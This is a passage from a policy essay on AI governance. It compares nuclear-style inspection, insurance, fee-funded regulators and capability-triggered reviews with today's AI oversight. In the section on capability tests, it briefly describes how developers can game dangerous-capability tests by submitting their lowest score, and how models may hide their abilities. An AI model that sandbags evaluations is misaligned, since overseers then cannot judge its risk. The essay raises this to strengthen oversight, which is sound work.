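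A voluntary pause is hard to check from outside. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. An embedded evaluator with access to the training schedule could answer that. Without one, a company can present an ordinary gap between training runs as caution.

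### Insurance with the disaster left out

Insurers are excluding AI from ordinary policies, much as they excluded terrorism after 2001, and those that do so won't inspect AI models. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted an exclusion for almost any claim involving AI.

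In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering insurance through Lloyd's for losses when a chatbot or other AI product performs badly. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines a safety standard and audits with insurance, much as Hartford Steam Boiler did. These policies mostly cover businesses that use AI, which have losses often enough for insurers to learn from them. Their premiums are little help in judging whether a frontier developer could cause a catastrophe.

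The nuclear model would apply to the developers themselves. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposed making frontier developers strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that cause, or easily could have caused, a catastrophe, and requiring them to insure against that liability. Strict liability means a victim doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. Including near misses would give insurers something to investigate in years without a catastrophe.

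AI developers could probably afford a shared charge after an accident, like the one on reactor owners. If five developers each promised $3 billion, the pool would be $15 billion, about the same as 95 reactors provide. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, and $3 billion is about 0.2% of that. Each company would have $3 billion at stake in its rivals' safety. The amount should depend on what inspectors find, to avoid the weakness of the flat charge on reactors. However, $15 billion would be far too little to cover the worst accidents that AI researchers worry about, and no insurance can cover human extinction.

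### An INPO for AI?

The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Four leading developers had already founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 for a similar purpose. Neither resembles the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors score each plant and whose members see how they rank.

AI developers share some of the risk that held the nuclear utilities together, since a disaster at one company would probably bring restrictions on all of them. But they compete more than the utilities did. American utilities mostly served separate territories, so an engineer borrowed from another company was no threat. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic's training systems would learn things worth billions of dollars.

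A body with its own permanent inspectors could avoid this problem. It could begin with matters that reveal few secrets, such as incident reports, methods for testing containment, and the time it takes to stop a model. If it ranked the companies privately before their chief executives, and an insurer used the scores to set premiums, it would have most of what made the nuclear institute effective. It would still need a regulator's backing, as the nuclear institute did at Peach Bottom, but the accord calls for companies to police themselves.

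*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. Shared rules would reduce the disadvantage a developer faces if it stops alone. OpenAI hasn't yet said where the first threshold lies or how a developer would pass the check.

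### Warnings and investigations

The UK institute's new work tracking whether models are becoming harder to monitor is the closest thing AI governance has to a warning unit. The work has a clear subject and the institute publishes the findings, which gives it an advantage over the American intelligence units that circulated secret reports. But ministers have no duty to respond, and they could end the work by giving the institute other priorities.

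AI has no permanent accident investigator. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI investigated with the security company CrowdStrike, while METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, produced their own reports. OpenAI also lets any employee propose an incident for publication, and says it investigates failures of its safeguards whether or not they did harm. This goes beyond what SB 53 requires. But OpenAI can still choose who investigates the next incident, and no one is responsible for following up on old recommendations after the investigators leave.

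### Who pays?

Most AI oversight depends on ordinary government budgets or on the companies themselves. New York's new office is a partial exception, because the RAISE Act lets it charge developers fees to fund its work, as Fisher Phillips reports. If the office cost $10 million a year and ten developers split the cost equally, each would pay $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue even for a company just at the $500 million revenue threshold.

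Like Finland's fuel charge, the charge is small enough to survive, but its payers are fewer and more powerful. Ten AI companies could easily hire lobbyists and would know exactly how much they were paying. The state legislature still controls how much the department may spend, so fees protect the office's income better than its freedom to spend it. A legal minimum number of qualified staff would be a useful second protection.

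### Reviews triggered by capability

Reviews on fixed dates can come too rarely when models are improving quickly and too often when progress is slow. If the computing power used for the largest training run grew only fourfold in a decade, a review every two years would make staff repeatedly re-examine nearly identical models.

A better rule would require a full outside review whenever any of these things happened:

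- a developer plans a training run with four times the computing power of the largest run in its last review
- a model passes an agreed score on dangerous-capability tests that outsiders run
- people's ability to monitor the developer's models falls below an agreed level
- two years have passed since the last review

The first three do not depend on an accident. If AI became ten times as capable during a decade without an incident, the reviews would continue, and nobody would have to persuade legislators who had lost interest to hold them. The date is included because safeguards can gradually weaken and experienced reviewers can leave even when capability is not increasing.

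Computing power is easy to count but an imperfect guide to danger. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every eight months, a developer could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train two years later with about 1.25 × 10²⁵, an eighth as many and well below California's threshold. Developers can also get more from a model after training. OpenAI combined 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and a rule about training runs would not have covered that.

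Capability tests catch some of this, but developers can game them. Suppose a model is above the threshold for review but has a 20% chance of scoring below it on any one run. A developer that can run the test five times and submit the lowest score has a 67% chance of escaping the review. The outside testers should therefore set the number of runs in advance and use the average score. They also have to look for models that hide their abilities, a problem that is much harder to solve by averaging.

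Developers might also move towards a threshold in many small steps. Measuring the total change since the last review, instead of the change since the last model, accounts for this. The thresholds will also become outdated. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer in the state's law every year, and it could recommend new thresholds at the same time.

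Lifland has a more basic objection. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models that cross a capability threshold without good enough safeguards. Experts will disagree about whether safeguards are good enough, and a company in a hurry will find some who say yes. A cap is simpler to enforce, but somebody still has to set the limit and decide when to raise it. A capability review could inform that decision, so the two ideas can work together.

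The trigger also needs an automatic consequence, or a developer could keep studying a problem indefinitely, as TEPCO did. For example, a new model could stay in containment by default, with no access to the company's code or the internet, until the outside reviewers accept the developer's case. Arguing would then prolong the containment, so the developer would have a reason to end it sooner by producing better evidence. Mistaken refusals would delay useful medicines and software, so developers should have a quick appeal with published reasons.

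### How long would each design last?

Only some of today's arrangements would need a public vote to end. "Promise" in the table includes government work that no statute requires.

| Design | AI counterpart | Law or promise? | Who could end it, and how quickly? | What would help it survive a quiet decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU AI Act | Law | A state legislature, or Congress by overriding the states, in months; the EU, probably in a year or more | Reports of near misses, and a 90-day deadline for a reply |
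| Inspectors | UK and US institutes, embedded assessors | Promise | A minister or a company, in weeks | A legal right of entry and the power to stop unsafe work |
| Repeated justification | Company frameworks, risk reports, safety reviews | Publishing is law in California; most of the content is a promise | The company, which must publish a change within 30 days | Outside reviewers who can refuse, on capability triggers |
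| Drills | OpenAI's containment tests and Control Room | Promise | OpenAI, in a day | Surprise tests that outsiders grade, with published response times |
| Pauses | Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait | Promise | Anthropic, in a day | A legal waiting period for every frontier developer |
| Insurance | A few specialist policies | Private contract | The insurer, usually at the yearly renewal | Compulsory cover and a shared charge after an accident |
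| Industry body | Frontier Model Forum, meetings under the accord | Promise | Any member, by leaving | Independent inspectors whose scores affect premiums |
| Protected money | New York's fees on developers | Law | The state legislature, in its next budget | A legal minimum of qualified staff |
| Warning unit | The UK institute's tracking of monitorability | Promise | A minister, in weeks | A named official who must answer each warning |
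| Memory | Outside reports on the July break-in | Promise | The company, at the next incident | A permanent investigator that keeps recommendations open |
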